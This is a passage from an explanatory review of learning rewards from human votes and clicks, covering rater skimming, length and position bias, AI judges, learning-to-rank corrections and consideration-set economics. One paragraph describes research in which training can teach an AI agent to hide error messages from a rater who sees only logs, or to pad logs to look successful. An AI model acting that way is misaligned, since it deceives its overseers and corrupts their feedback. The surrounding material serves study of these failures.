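Reading data might help correct for this, depending on how developers use it. Chang and colleagues predicted votes from gaze and mouse movements and were right 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for reward models that saw only the text. But people also linger on what they already like. In the study with blurred text, raters went back to the answer they chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. So a reward model that learns from lingering can predict votes better without correcting any of the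 raters' oversights. A more careful use would give less weight to a vote if the rater never reached the part where the answers differ.

People can also read every word of an answer and still give one of its qualities too little weight, as they did with the colored boxes in Conlon's experiment.

### Longer answers and earlier answers

Length is the most familiar example of a feature that may influence people's choices more than it should. *BA-DPO* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons. In 59% of the judgments, one answer was clearly longer than the other (by a ratio of about 1.5), and people chose the longer one in 73% of these. In Bradley-Terry terms, this corresponds to an advantage of 0.99 units for the longer answer, almost exactly B's advantage over A in the running example.

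Some of that advantage is probably real, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that people tended to favor the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that tried two ways of removing the effect of length altogether. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people did want the longer answer. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the 73% is a mistake. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to compare an answer with a padded version that adds words but no information.

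Answer order is less of a worry with human raters. Neither de Langis and colleagues nor *Cheems* found a significant preference for one position. Even if some raters always picked the first answer, showing the answers in random order would keep this from favoring either one. If 20% of people picked the first answer regardless, the estimated gap between A and B would shrink from 1 to about 0.78, with B still ahead.

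When AI judges replace people, the order of the answers matters again. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested such judges in many languages. They gave the same verdict on overall quality in both orders only 70% of the time. In 16% of comparisons they picked whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time.

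### What never reaches the screen

Careful reading doesn't help when raters aren't shown something they need to know. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which an AI agent carries out tasks on someone's computer and the rater sees only a log. If the rater doesn't suspect that the agent might hide error messages, training can teach it to hide them. If the rater is too suspicious, training can teach the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants, to prove that it succeeded.

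Whole answers can be missing too. The developer chooses where the displayed answers come from, which is usually the model in training or an earlier version of it, and sometimes human writers. If none of these sources produces a better answer, that answer gets no votes, and the reward model can score it only by extrapolating from other answers. The traveler in the hotel example missed the best hotel because it was on page four, but here the developer has left the better answer out of the comparison entirely.

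Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, states a condition for avoiding this gap. Any pair of answers that the original model could produce must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the comparisons. Drawing both answers at random from that model satisfies the condition automatically. But this covers only the answers that the original model already gives, and under the formula with π₀, an answer that starts with zero probability keeps it however good it is. (Kallus also shows how to learn without assuming the Bradley-Terry curve. The method still assumes that votes depend only on the difference in reward, so it doesn't correct for skimming that favors one answer.)

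Developers can also collect new votes during training, as the model's answers change. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents this as a remedy for the limited coverage of fixed sets of votes. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) also choose the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about the reward differences relevant to improving the model.

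The selection can also change how displayed answers rank against each other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of raters, who value three answers as follows:

| Answer | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When raters compare only X and Y, Y wins very narrowly. If we add Z, which is nobody's favorite, and raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores put X above Y, because X beats Z 86% of the time and Y beats Z only 63% of the time. Adding near-copies of an answer can have a similar effect, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a good method should give the same scores with or without them.

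### Choosing from more than two answers

Showing people more answers makes them more likely to see a good one. If the original model gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 19% with two draws and 41% with five.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, trained language models on choices from larger sets. They generated several answers to each question, ranked them, and used either the best answer or the top few. They tried two models of choice: the logit formula and a rank-based model, in which the chance of choosing an answer depends on its rank, not on how far ahead it is. The table shows how often the trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, beat reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo according to an AI judge.

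| Training data | Model of choice | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Bradley-Terry (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Pairs | Rank-based | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Best of five | Logit | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Best of five | Rank-based | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Top two of five, in order | Rank-based | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The raw win rate rises by almost 13 percentage points from the first row to the last, but the length-adjusted rate rises by less than one, so much of the gain on this test may come from longer answers. On a second test, of technical problems, the win rate rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, with no adjustment for length. Ranking the top three or four answers instead of the top two did not consistently improve the results further.

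Tang and Feng's rankings came from an existing reward model, so fatigue didn't affect them. A person reading five answers has two and a half times as much text as a person reading two, and may skim more of it. In the snack experiment, people looked at a much smaller share of the items in larger displays. A rater may weigh all five answers if they are short, but that isn't a safe assumption if they are long.

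### Ties, "neither" and repeated votes

A forced choice between two bad answers looks the same as a choice between two good ones. Suppose raters can say "neither is acceptable", and two questions get these votes:

| | First answer | Second answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Question 2 | 15% | 5% | 80% |

If we ignore the "neither" votes, the first answer wins 75% of the time on both questions and leads by 1.1 units. If we treat "neither" as a third option worth zero, the first answer scores +1.1 on question 1 and −1.67 on question 2. The "neither" option sets the zero point, which comparing the two answers alone can't do, much as the option of buying nothing did in Manzini and Mariotti's model. This works only if raters apply roughly the same standard of acceptability to every question.

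*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons, lets raters say that both answers are very bad. A tie means something else, since two excellent answers can tie. Training often discards ties, as *BA-DPO* did with 26% of the MultiPref judgments, although *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows how to keep them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. These options need separate buttons because a developer should find better answers when both are bad, but a better-informed rater when the rater can't judge.

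Asking the same person twice also helps distinguish disagreement from indifference when votes split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what such a split can mean when raters have to choose, assuming that people with no preference flip a coin.

| Reason for the even split | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their earlier vote | Raters say "neither" when they can |
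|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous votes can't distinguish the three cases, however many there are. Repeated votes pick out the second, because

(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement within a rater) = τ / 2,

where τ measures how much people's stable preferences differ. A "neither" option picks out the third. The distinction affects what a developer should do, which is to average the votes in the first case, personalize the answers in the second, and ask something else in the third.

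People often change their answers when they compare the same options again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each person picked their favorite 80% of the time. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones.

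Asking people to repeat a comparison can't detect a stable habit of skimming. Someone who always stops after the first paragraph will tend to vote the same way both times, just as someone with a firm preference would.

### Asking for reasons and coaching raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* also requires a short written reason for each preference. These reasons can expose some errors, such as a misread question, but they are a poor record of what the person weighed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare answers and then explain their choices. Four times for each person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One person picked an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

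This doesn't prove that the original votes were careless. People could see only one answer while they wrote, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. But a convincing reason is weak evidence that the rater considered what it mentions.

Bad votes can also go unnoticed later. Wu reversed some votes before training reward models on them, and reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons, where real raters are least reliable, did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. With half the votes reversed at random, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, even though the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew. The scores also tracked answer length more closely than they did without the reversals.

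Another approach is to change how people vote so that it matches the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move cost 1 point, each coin earned 1, and reaching the goal earned 50. A learning system might assume that people prefer the clip with more points, or the clip whose decisions fall less far short of the best ones. A clip that collects coins while driving away from the goal can win on the first rule and lose on the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people toward each rule:

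| Change | People per group | Votes moved toward the rule? | Learned reward improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
| Teach people the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules | Only for the decision rule |
| Teach it in one game, then vote in another | 10 | Only for the points rule | Yes, for both |
| Reword the question | 9 | Clearly only for the points rule | Yes, for both |

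The reworded question for the points rule was which path had "better immediate outcomes". When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random outcomes to the game, rewording the question no longer clearly shifted answers toward the intended rule.

So a developer can change what votes mean by changing the instructions. But the groups were small and everyone had learned the true point values in advance, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who are still working out what they value. Even with coaching, raters also can't see a better answer that is missing from the screen.

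### Combining comparisons with everyday choices

The three approaches covered so far treat an unchosen option differently:

| | Economic inference from choices | Inverse reinforcement learning | Learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Choices as menus, prices or displays vary | Actions in a known environment | Votes on options that someone selected and displayed |
| Usual assumption about an unchosen option | The person may have missed it, within limits set by a model of attention | The person could have taken it and decided against it | The person weighed everything on the screen |
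| What stays ambiguous | Which combination of preferences and attention is right | What the person wants, and how they decide | Whether votes reflect liking or skimming, and whether any option is good |
| Typical failure | A wrong model of attention gives a confident but wrong ranking | An option the person has never heard of looks like one they dislike | Features that catch the eye score too high, and better options get no votes |

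The approaches also grew out of different aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as a culture of inference, concerned with recovering preferences and constraints from data, and reinforcement learning as a culture of control, concerned with finding good actions.

Combining comparisons with everyday choices shows both how much a person likes an option and how often they think of it. In the running example, B wins 73% of comparisons in which the person weighs both options, but only 22% of everyday choices. Dividing 22% by 73% shows that they consider B on 30% of everyday occasions. An assistant with both kinds of data would know that B is worth suggesting and that the person probably won't think of it unprompted.

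This calculation requires the person's tastes and consistency to be the same in both settings. If they answered the comparison less carefully and chose B only 62% of the time, the estimate of how often they consider B would rise to 35%, which is a small error. If the raters and users were different people with different tastes, the error could be much larger.

Everyday choices can also reflect things a rater doesn't know. Someone who has eaten at two restaurants can judge them better than someone comparing their menus on a screen. Combining everyday choices with raters' comparisons helps least when people overlook the same thing in both. If someone overlooks fees both when opening a bank account and when comparing two accounts on a screen, both kinds of data will suggest that they don't mind paying fees.

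## What happens where clicks and purchases already serve as reward?

Developers of search engines and recommendation systems have long trained these systems on clicks, so they already correct for what people noticed. They usually do this by estimating how often people look at each position on the page. This works well when the same item, or a very similar one, appears in different positions. If every item keeps its place, developers can't tell from the clicks whether people disliked an item or never saw it.

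*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which a recommendation system receives information about the user, recommends an item, and gets a reward if the user clicks on it or buys it. There is often no separate reward model, so any error in interpreting clicks directly affects what the system learns to show.

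### A click requires a look

The examination hypothesis holds that people click on a result only if they have looked at it and found it relevant:

P(click) = P(the person examines the result) · P(the person finds it relevant).

*Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits the idea to Richardson and colleagues and its formal version to Craswell and colleagues. "Relevant" here means only that the person would click after looking at the result. In the simplest version, the position-based model, the chance that a person examines a result depends only on its place in the list.

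Suppose a travel site lists the Station Hotel first and the Garden Hotel second, and everyone looks at the first listing but only half look at the second. If 20% of visitors click on the Station and 15% click on the Garden, the Garden has the higher relevance despite getting fewer clicks, because 30% (15/50) of the visitors who look at it click, compared with 20% for the Station.

Examination is close to what economists call consideration. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, describe higher results as more likely to be "considered (i.e. discovered and viewed)". The examination probability plays the same role as Manzini and Mariotti's consideration probability, except that it depends on the position instead of the option. This is a practical advantage, because a website can move an option to another position and measure how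 clicks change.

The second stage differs from the choice in consideration-set models, such as those in *Consider or Choose?* (2023). A person looking at search results can click on several or none, so a click on the Garden doesn't mean they prefer it to the Station.

The position-based model is also only one account of how people look at results. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) lets the effect of position vary with the search, which makes sense if someone looking for one particular website stops sooner than someone comparing hotels. It also describes the cascade model, in which people read from the top and stop at their first click. If the travel site's visitors behave like that, the 80% who didn't click on the Station all look at the Garden. The Garden's relevance is then 15/80, or about 19%, slightly below the Station's 20%, whereas the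 position-based model ranks the Garden higher from the same clicks.

### Giving more weight to clicks from lower down

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects the training data with inverse propensity weighting. If people examine a position with probability p, each click there counts as 1/p clicks. Out of 1,000 visitors, the Station's 200 clicks in first place count once each, and the Garden's 150 clicks in second place count twice, making 300. On average this recovers each result's relevance, because a result of relevance r gets clicks at a rate of p · r, and dividing by p leaves r.

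The method doesn't require interpreting missing clicks, but it works only if every relevant result has some chance of being seen. The estimated probabilities of being seen can all be wrong by the same factor, because that doesn't change the order of the results.

Joachims and colleagues first tested this with simulated clicks on results whose relevance human judges had rated. The simulated users looked at the tenth result only 10% of the time, and about a third of their clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the ranking trained without weights barely improved, while the one trained with weights approached the quality of a ranking trained on all the human ratings.

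For small datasets, however, the unweighted method did better. A few clicks from low positions carry very large weights, so chance has a large effect on the result. Capping the weights helped. Rough estimates of how often people look at low positions were still useful if they were too high, but underestimates could do harm.

Joachims and colleagues then used the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. People examined the least-viewed positions about 12% as often as the top position, so a click there counted roughly eight times as much as a click at the top. The resulting ranking clearly beat the engine's hand-tuned one in a live comparison.

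### Measuring how often people look

The most direct way to measure examination is to move results at random. Suppose the travel site sometimes swaps its top two hotels, and the Station's click rate falls from 20% to 10% when it is in second place. The hotel is the same, so people must look at second place half as often as first. Economists get this kind of evidence when a product sells out, but the developer can produce it at will. The drawback is that some users get a worse list.

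Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by using changes that happen anyway. Companies often compare two or more ranking systems by running them at once, and the systems put many of the same results in different positions. If each search goes to a randomly chosen system, each difference works like a small swap experiment. On a search engine for scientific papers, this method and deliberate swaps gave similar estimates from about 53,000 searches in total, with more precise estimates from the existing changes.

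A second test used 877,689 Google Drive searches. The two ranking systems there gave the same top five results for about three-quarters of them, so there was much less variation to learn from. The estimates still closely matched those from deliberate swaps.

The third approach is to estimate examination and relevance together from ordinary clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) does this without random changes. This approach is the easiest of the three to run, but it depends on a good model of relevance, which is what the developer is trying to learn. When Agarwal and colleagues ran an earlier method of this type on the Google Drive data, its estimates differed a lot from those from the swaps, though raw click rates differed even more.

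### When every item keeps its place

If the Station is always first and the Garden always second, the clicks fit many explanations:

| People who look at second place | Garden's relevance | Better hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | Station |
| 75% | 20% | Equal |
| 50% | 30% | Garden |
| 25% | 60% | Garden |

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, point out that existing methods report a single value for each quantity without showing how uncertain it is. They instead train a model to give a range of likely values. They acknowledge that the training could in theory shrink this range to a single point, so it is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

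Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when the ambiguity disappears for two-tower models, which companies including Airbnb and Yandex have used. One part of the model (a "tower") scores an item from its features, and the other scores its position and sometimes other things, such as the type of device. The model adds the scores and turns the total into a chance of a click:

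P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(position score + relevance score))).

After training, the developer ranks items by the relevance score alone. If no item ever changes position, we can add 1 to the position score for second place and subtract 1 from the relevance score of every item shown there without changing any prediction. Comparisons between the relevance scores of items shown in different positions are therefore arbitrary.

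Items that move between positions solve this, even if no item appears in every position. If one item appears in first and second place, and another in second and third, second place links the other two, and the scores for all three positions become comparable.

The model can also compare the Garden with a similar hotel that sometimes appears first, as long as the model's relevance scores change smoothly with the features. But similar items are harder to find when the model uses more features, and a model with fewer features may leave out something people care about.

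#### Why a better ranking can produce worse data

Earlier studies had found that two-tower models got worse as the logging policy, the system that collected the clicks, got better. The suspected cause was that a good ranking puts all the relevant items at the top, which confounds the two scores.

Hager and colleagues show that, given enough data, the logging policy (how the old system ranked items) doesn't affect the estimates if the model can describe people's behavior correctly and there is enough overlap between positions. It can affect them when the model's errors are related to where items appear. For example, the old system might have used guest reviews that the new model lacks. Well-reviewed hotels then fill the top places and get more clicks than the features it has can explain. The new model may attribute the extra clicks to position, and so undervalue the hotels with the best reviews.

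In simulations with a million searches, the estimates were correct even under the strongest logging policy when the model matched the users, but otherwise the errors grew as the rankings became less random. A design flaw caused part of the decline in earlier studies, which had sorted results by expert ratings that the model couldn't fully predict from its features.

Hager and colleagues also tried giving more weight to items in positions where they rarely appeared. This removed the extra error from the logging policy if the rankings included some randomness, but had no effect when every item kept the same position. It did not remove the error from using the wrong model.

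### People who look further down the page

An average examination rate can be wrong for the people who made a particular search. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 299,417 searches by 5,168 users of a commercial search engine. They estimated that some groups of users looked at little beyond the first result, others read much further, and a few favored positions in the middle.

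This causes bias when people who differ in how they look through results also search for different things. Suppose visitors who want a hotel in this town look at second place 50% of the time, but the average across all the site's users is 40%. The usual correction would divide the Garden's 15% click rate by 40% and estimate its relevance at 37.5%, while dividing by the correct 50% gives 30%. Niu and colleagues instead average only over the people who made each search, weighting each person by how often they made it.

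They compared the methods on a million simulated searches by ten types of user. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant results are near the top.

| Examination rate used for the weights | Rates known | Rates estimated from clicks |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Average of all users | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| The individual user's own rate | 0.690 | 0.690 |
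| Average of the people who made that search | 0.706 | 0.700 |

A model trained on the human ratings scored 0.713. Correcting for how often the average user looks at each position barely helped when those rates were known, and did worse than no correction when they had to be estimated. Using each user's own rate is right in principle, but it gives huge weights at low positions to people who rarely look there.

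Niu and colleagues' method also gave the best results on the real searches. But they used clicks to infer where each person looked, and assumed that everyone agrees on which results are relevant. The method could mistake a person with unusual tastes for one who looks in unusual places, and without eye-tracking we can't tell how many of the groups are real.

### Clicks that come from trust

People also tend to click on top results because they trust the search engine to put the best ones first. This is called trust bias, and it differs from position bias because it affects people who have already looked at the results.

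Suppose people who look at an irrelevant hotel click on it 10% of the time when it's in first place and never when it's in second. Then some of the Station's clicks are due to its position, and its relevance is only (0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 11%. Dividing by the examination rate doesn't correct this, because everyone looks at the hotel in first place, so the estimate stays at 20%.

Trust also upsets the swap experiment. If half of people look at second place, the Station would keep only 28% of its clicks after moving there, while a hotel with a relevance of 50% would keep 45%. There is no longer one ratio that describes the two positions, so no single weight is right for every hotel. (If people clicked on irrelevant results equally often in every position they looked at, the errors wouldn't change which ranking came out best.)

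In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) treat examination and trust as separate influences on clicks and penalize a model when its relevance scores carry information about either. In simulations with both position bias and trust bias, their method scored 0.740 on a scale similar to the one above, compared with 0.715 for a method that jointly estimates examination and relevance. With position bias alone, the best existing method scored only 0.005 lower than theirs.

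### Purchases depend on the competition

A traveler may click on five hotels but usually books only one, so a booking depends on the other hotels on the page. A mediocre hotel can sell well if it always appears next to worse ones. This is part of exposure bias, in which a system's past recommendations distort what it later learns about people's preferences.

Choice models such as logit account for competition between options, but they have to assume how a new option affects the others. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example in which people pick one option 88% of the time and another 12%, until a third option is added and takes about a quarter of the choices. Under logit, the first two shares fall in proportion, to 66.5% and 9%. Under the exponomial model, the weaker option loses a larger fraction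 of its share than the stronger one does, and the shares fall to 70.2% and 5.3%.

Krause and Oosterhuis's own model learns this pattern from the data. To test it, they simulated 500 people, each making up to 500 choices from sets of four items drawn from a pool of 500. They showed 25 of the items only with very popular competitors, then only with very unpopular ones. The items hadn't changed, so a good method should rank them the same both times. The table shows how many places their average rank moved.

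| How the simulated people chose | Logit | Exponomial | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logit assumes | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| As the exponomial model assumes | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| In neither way | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The learned model was the most stable in every case, though its shift of 1.6 is too large to be due to chance. Simply showing the 25 items almost twice as often had less effect, moving them less than one place in all three models.

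Even the largest shift is modest in a catalog of 500 items. The simulated people also compared all four items every time, and the models were given those four items. So the test shows that Krause and Oosterhuis's method can correct for unequal competition, but it doesn't show whether the method can correct for shoppers who skip some of the items on the page.

### How a ranking trains the next one

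Recommendation systems keep learning from the clicks on their own recommendations. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the items displayed shape what people do, the system trains on that behavior, and the training determines what it displays next.

If the site ranks the two hotels by raw clicks, an early accident can become permanent. The Station starts first and stays there, with 20% against the Garden's 15%. Had the Garden started first, it would have stayed there, with 30% against the Station's 10%. Whichever hotel starts first keeps its place unless the other is more than twice as relevant. More clicks never correct this, because they all come from the same order. With the right weights, the site would estimate 20% for the Station and 30% for the Garden, and move the Garden up at the next update.

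Weighting clicks can't help a hotel that is never shown, because it has no clicks. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that only recommended items receive feedback, so retraining on that feedback makes the data less and less representative. Testing the system on the same feedback hides the problem, because the test mostly covers items the system already favors. People's preferences may also change in response to what they see, in which case the system partly creates the preferences it measures.

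The remedy is to show some items whose appeal is still uncertain. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* argues that more varied recommendations can improve learning and give items a fairer chance. Some of these items will turn out to be poor, so users get some worse recommendations now in exchange for better ones later.

A new ranking trained on weighted clicks can also be worse than the current one, especially when there are few clicks. Gupta's method trains the new ranking to improve a cautious estimate of its quality, which makes it very likely to be at least as good as the current one. That guarantee requires a correct model of how people click, but a second method protects against a worse ranking even when the model is wrong. Neither method can reveal how much people would like a hotel that the site has never shown them.

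## When is a reward inferred from choices good enough to act on?

A reward inferred from choices is good enough to act on when the decision depends only on how people would choose under conditions like those that produced the data. If a system changes what people notice, the reward must also be accurate for options they used to overlook. Even then, it may not match what people value, because people sometimes know all their options and still don't choose what they would want on reflection.

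### When the hidden set doesn't matter

Suppose a ferry company plans to raise its fare from $5 to $7, and the city wants to know how much commuters would lose. At $5, 30% of commuters take the ferry. The share falls steadily as the fare rises, to 20% at $6 and 10% at $7. Each rider loses the amount the fare could rise before they would switch, up to $2. So 70% of commuters lose nothing, 10% lose the full $2, and the other 20% lose $1 on average, which makes the average loss across all commuters 40 cents (ignoring any effect of income). This result is the same whether the 70% dislike the ferry or have never heard of it.

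Bhattacharya and Martin prove a general version of this. They define a person's loss as the payment that would make them as well off as before the price change, and they compute the whole distribution of losses from demand alone. Any number of prices can change, and what people consider can depend on their tastes in any way. But each person's consideration set must stay the same as prices and incomes change.

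To check whether a payment of a dollars would cover someone's loss, imagine offering them each option on the better of two deals: the old price without the payment, or the new price with it. If they pick something on the new deal, the payment is enough. If they pick something on the old deal, it isn't, because nothing they could get after the change is as good. They choose from the same consideration set either way, so the analyst doesn't need to know what is in it. For price rises,

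P(loss ≤ a) = Σ qⱼ(a), where the sum runs over every option whose price rises by a or less.

Here qⱼ(a) is the share of people who would choose option j from this imaginary list. Bhattacharya and Martin illustrate the method with the end of US tax credits for clean vehicles, using invented price rises. For a payment of $5,000, the list looks like this:

| Option | Price rise | Better deal | If the buyer picks it, $5,000 is |
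|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current car | $0 | New price, with the payment | Enough |
| Car that never had a credit | $0 | New price, with the payment | Enough |
| Car with a small credit | $3,750 | New price, with the payment | Enough |
| Car with a large credit | $7,500 | Old price, without the payment | Not enough |

The analyst still has to know how people would choose at these prices, which may never have occurred together.

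The theorem holds because a model with full consideration can reproduce any model with stable limited consideration. Bhattacharya and Martin rescale the values of the options a person considers to lie between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and give every other option a value between −2 and −1. A person who considered everything and had these values would make the same choices and suffer the same losses. So demand can't show whether people overlook the ferry or dislike it too much to take it at any fare. A city that only wants to know what the fare rise costs can work that out without knowing which is true.

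Stable consideration is plausible when people draw up a shortlist before they see exact prices. Bhattacharya and Martin cite evidence that Americans choose which car insurers and banks to investigate before they see quotes or interest rates. Stable consideration is less plausible on a website where people filter out anything above a certain price. If price rises can only shrink people's consideration sets, the sum in the formula becomes an upper limit on the share of people whose loss is at most a. Subtracting the share of people who lose an option from their set gives a lower limit.

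Surveys can help estimate that share. If three products' consideration rates fall by 4, 3 and 2 percentage points, between 4% and 9% of people have lost at least one of them. In the vehicle example, if at most 10% of buyers lose an option, at least 90% lose no more than $7,500.

The average loss can still be almost anything. Suppose a free service starts to charge $10. Nine in ten users keep considering it and would pay more than $10, but the rest filter out everything that isn't free. Each user in the first group loses $10, and each user in the second loses whatever the service was worth to them. The average loss is $11 if the service was worth $20 to the second group, and $109 if it was worth $1,000. Demand is the same in both cases, because people who have stopped considering the service no longer respond to its price.

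### When the system changes what people see

Two towns could have exactly the ferry demand described above, even if everyone in the first knows about the ferry and only 40% of people in the second do. In the second town, three-quarters of those who know about the ferry take it at $5. The fare rise costs both towns 40 cents per commuter. But if a journey-planning app puts the ferry at the top of everyone's screen, ridership in the first town needn't change, while in the second it could rise from 30% to 75%, if the people who hadn't heard of the ferry have similar tastes to those who had.

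A reward model that assumes people consider every option would treat the second town like the first, so the app might never suggest the ferry. The model could predict every choice under the old display and still rank the options wrongly, as with options A and B. Accurate predictions under the old display are therefore a poor test of a reward model that will help design a new display.

We could tell the towns apart by offering a very large subsidy. If the fare fell so low that everyone who considered the ferry took it, ridership would reach 100% in the first town but stop at 40% in the second. This assumes that anyone who considers the ferry would take it if paid enough.

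A similar problem arises when people know about an option but not everything about it. Abaluck and Compiani (2021), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, point out that buyers' responses to price are enough to predict the prices firms will charge after a merger, whether or not buyers are well informed, but not what buyers will do once they learn something new. Yet of 350 articles in leading economics journals that estimated discrete choice models, 90% assumed fully informed consumers.

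Their remedy assumes that people investigate products in order of how good they look at first sight. Suppose shoppers can see prices but have to pick up a packet to read its nutrition label. If a shopper would like some product better overall than the most nutritious one in the shop, that product must look better at first sight, since it can't be more nutritious. The shopper will therefore have checked it earlier. So anyone who reads the most nutritious product's label will choose the best product for them, even if they haven't read every label.

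Only these shoppers respond to a change in that product's nutrition. The analyst can therefore use the change to isolate them, and see how strongly they weigh a rival's nutrition against its price. If s₁ is the most nutritious product's share, z is nutrition and x is something visible such as price,

(value of z) / (value of x) = (∂²s₁/∂z₁∂zⱼ) / (∂²s₁/∂z₁∂xⱼ).

Abaluck and Compiani tested this with people choosing among three books whose discounts they could see only at a cost. An ordinary logit model undervalued the discounts, while the new method recovered the preferences that people showed when the discounts were visible. It also predicted how revealing the discounts would change their choices, which is the kind of test that matters for a system that will give people new information. The method needs a lot of data, because it measures how one response changes with another, and the analyst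 must know the attribute that shoppers can't see.

#### Predicting choices from a new menu

Removing options is easier to evaluate than adding them. Bhattacharya and Martin show that, if people's attention to the remaining options doesn't change, demand before the removal reveals how much people lose. To value an added option, an analyst needs demand after its arrival, because earlier choices don't show how attractive people find an option they couldn't yet consider.

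When a new menu combines familiar options, an analyst can at least calculate a range for the share of people who will choose each one. Suppose 80% of commuters choose the car over the bus, 70% choose it over the train, and each commuter has a fixed ranking. When all three are available, between 50% and 70% will drive. The share is 50% if the 20% who prefer the bus to the car and the 30% who prefer the train to the car are entirely different people, and 70% if everyone in the first group is also in the second. Logit gives a single figure of about 60%, but only by assuming how much the two groups overlap.

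Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, extend this idea to larger problems, such as predicting whether viewers will watch a title after a streaming service adds others. They allow any mixture of tastes in the population, even one with infinitely many types, and find the lowest and highest choice probabilities that fit the existing data. If the observed choices impose r restrictions, it is enough to check populations with at most r + 2 types, because these can produce every value in the range. They also show how to account for sampling error in both bounds.

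A developer could act on such a range when every value in it supports the same decision. If the city will keep a parking lot open when at least 45% of commuters drive, the range of 50% to 70% is good enough. If the threshold is 60%, the city needs more data.

Scheid and colleagues assume that analysts know the menus, and they don't model hidden consideration. If each commuter overlooks the same options on the new menu as before, the range still holds, because overlooking the train has the same effect on choices as intensely disliking it. But if the new menu comes with an app that draws attention to the train, people who had never considered it may stop driving, and the true share could fall below 50%.

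### When people know their options

Even if an analyst knows exactly which options a person weighed, the person may not have chosen what is best for herself. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes a smoker who knows she could quit and believes that quitting would be better for her, but keeps smoking from weakness of will. Hersch also describes a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger. Both people make these choices without overlooking any options.

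Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study the first kind of gap. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take it away. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so the harm comes entirely from how it interprets users' behavior.

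In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets a value of v from each item until it loses interest, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Viewing an item also uses up time worth W. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user then moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. For a user who visits the platform,

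average number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W · p / (1 − p).

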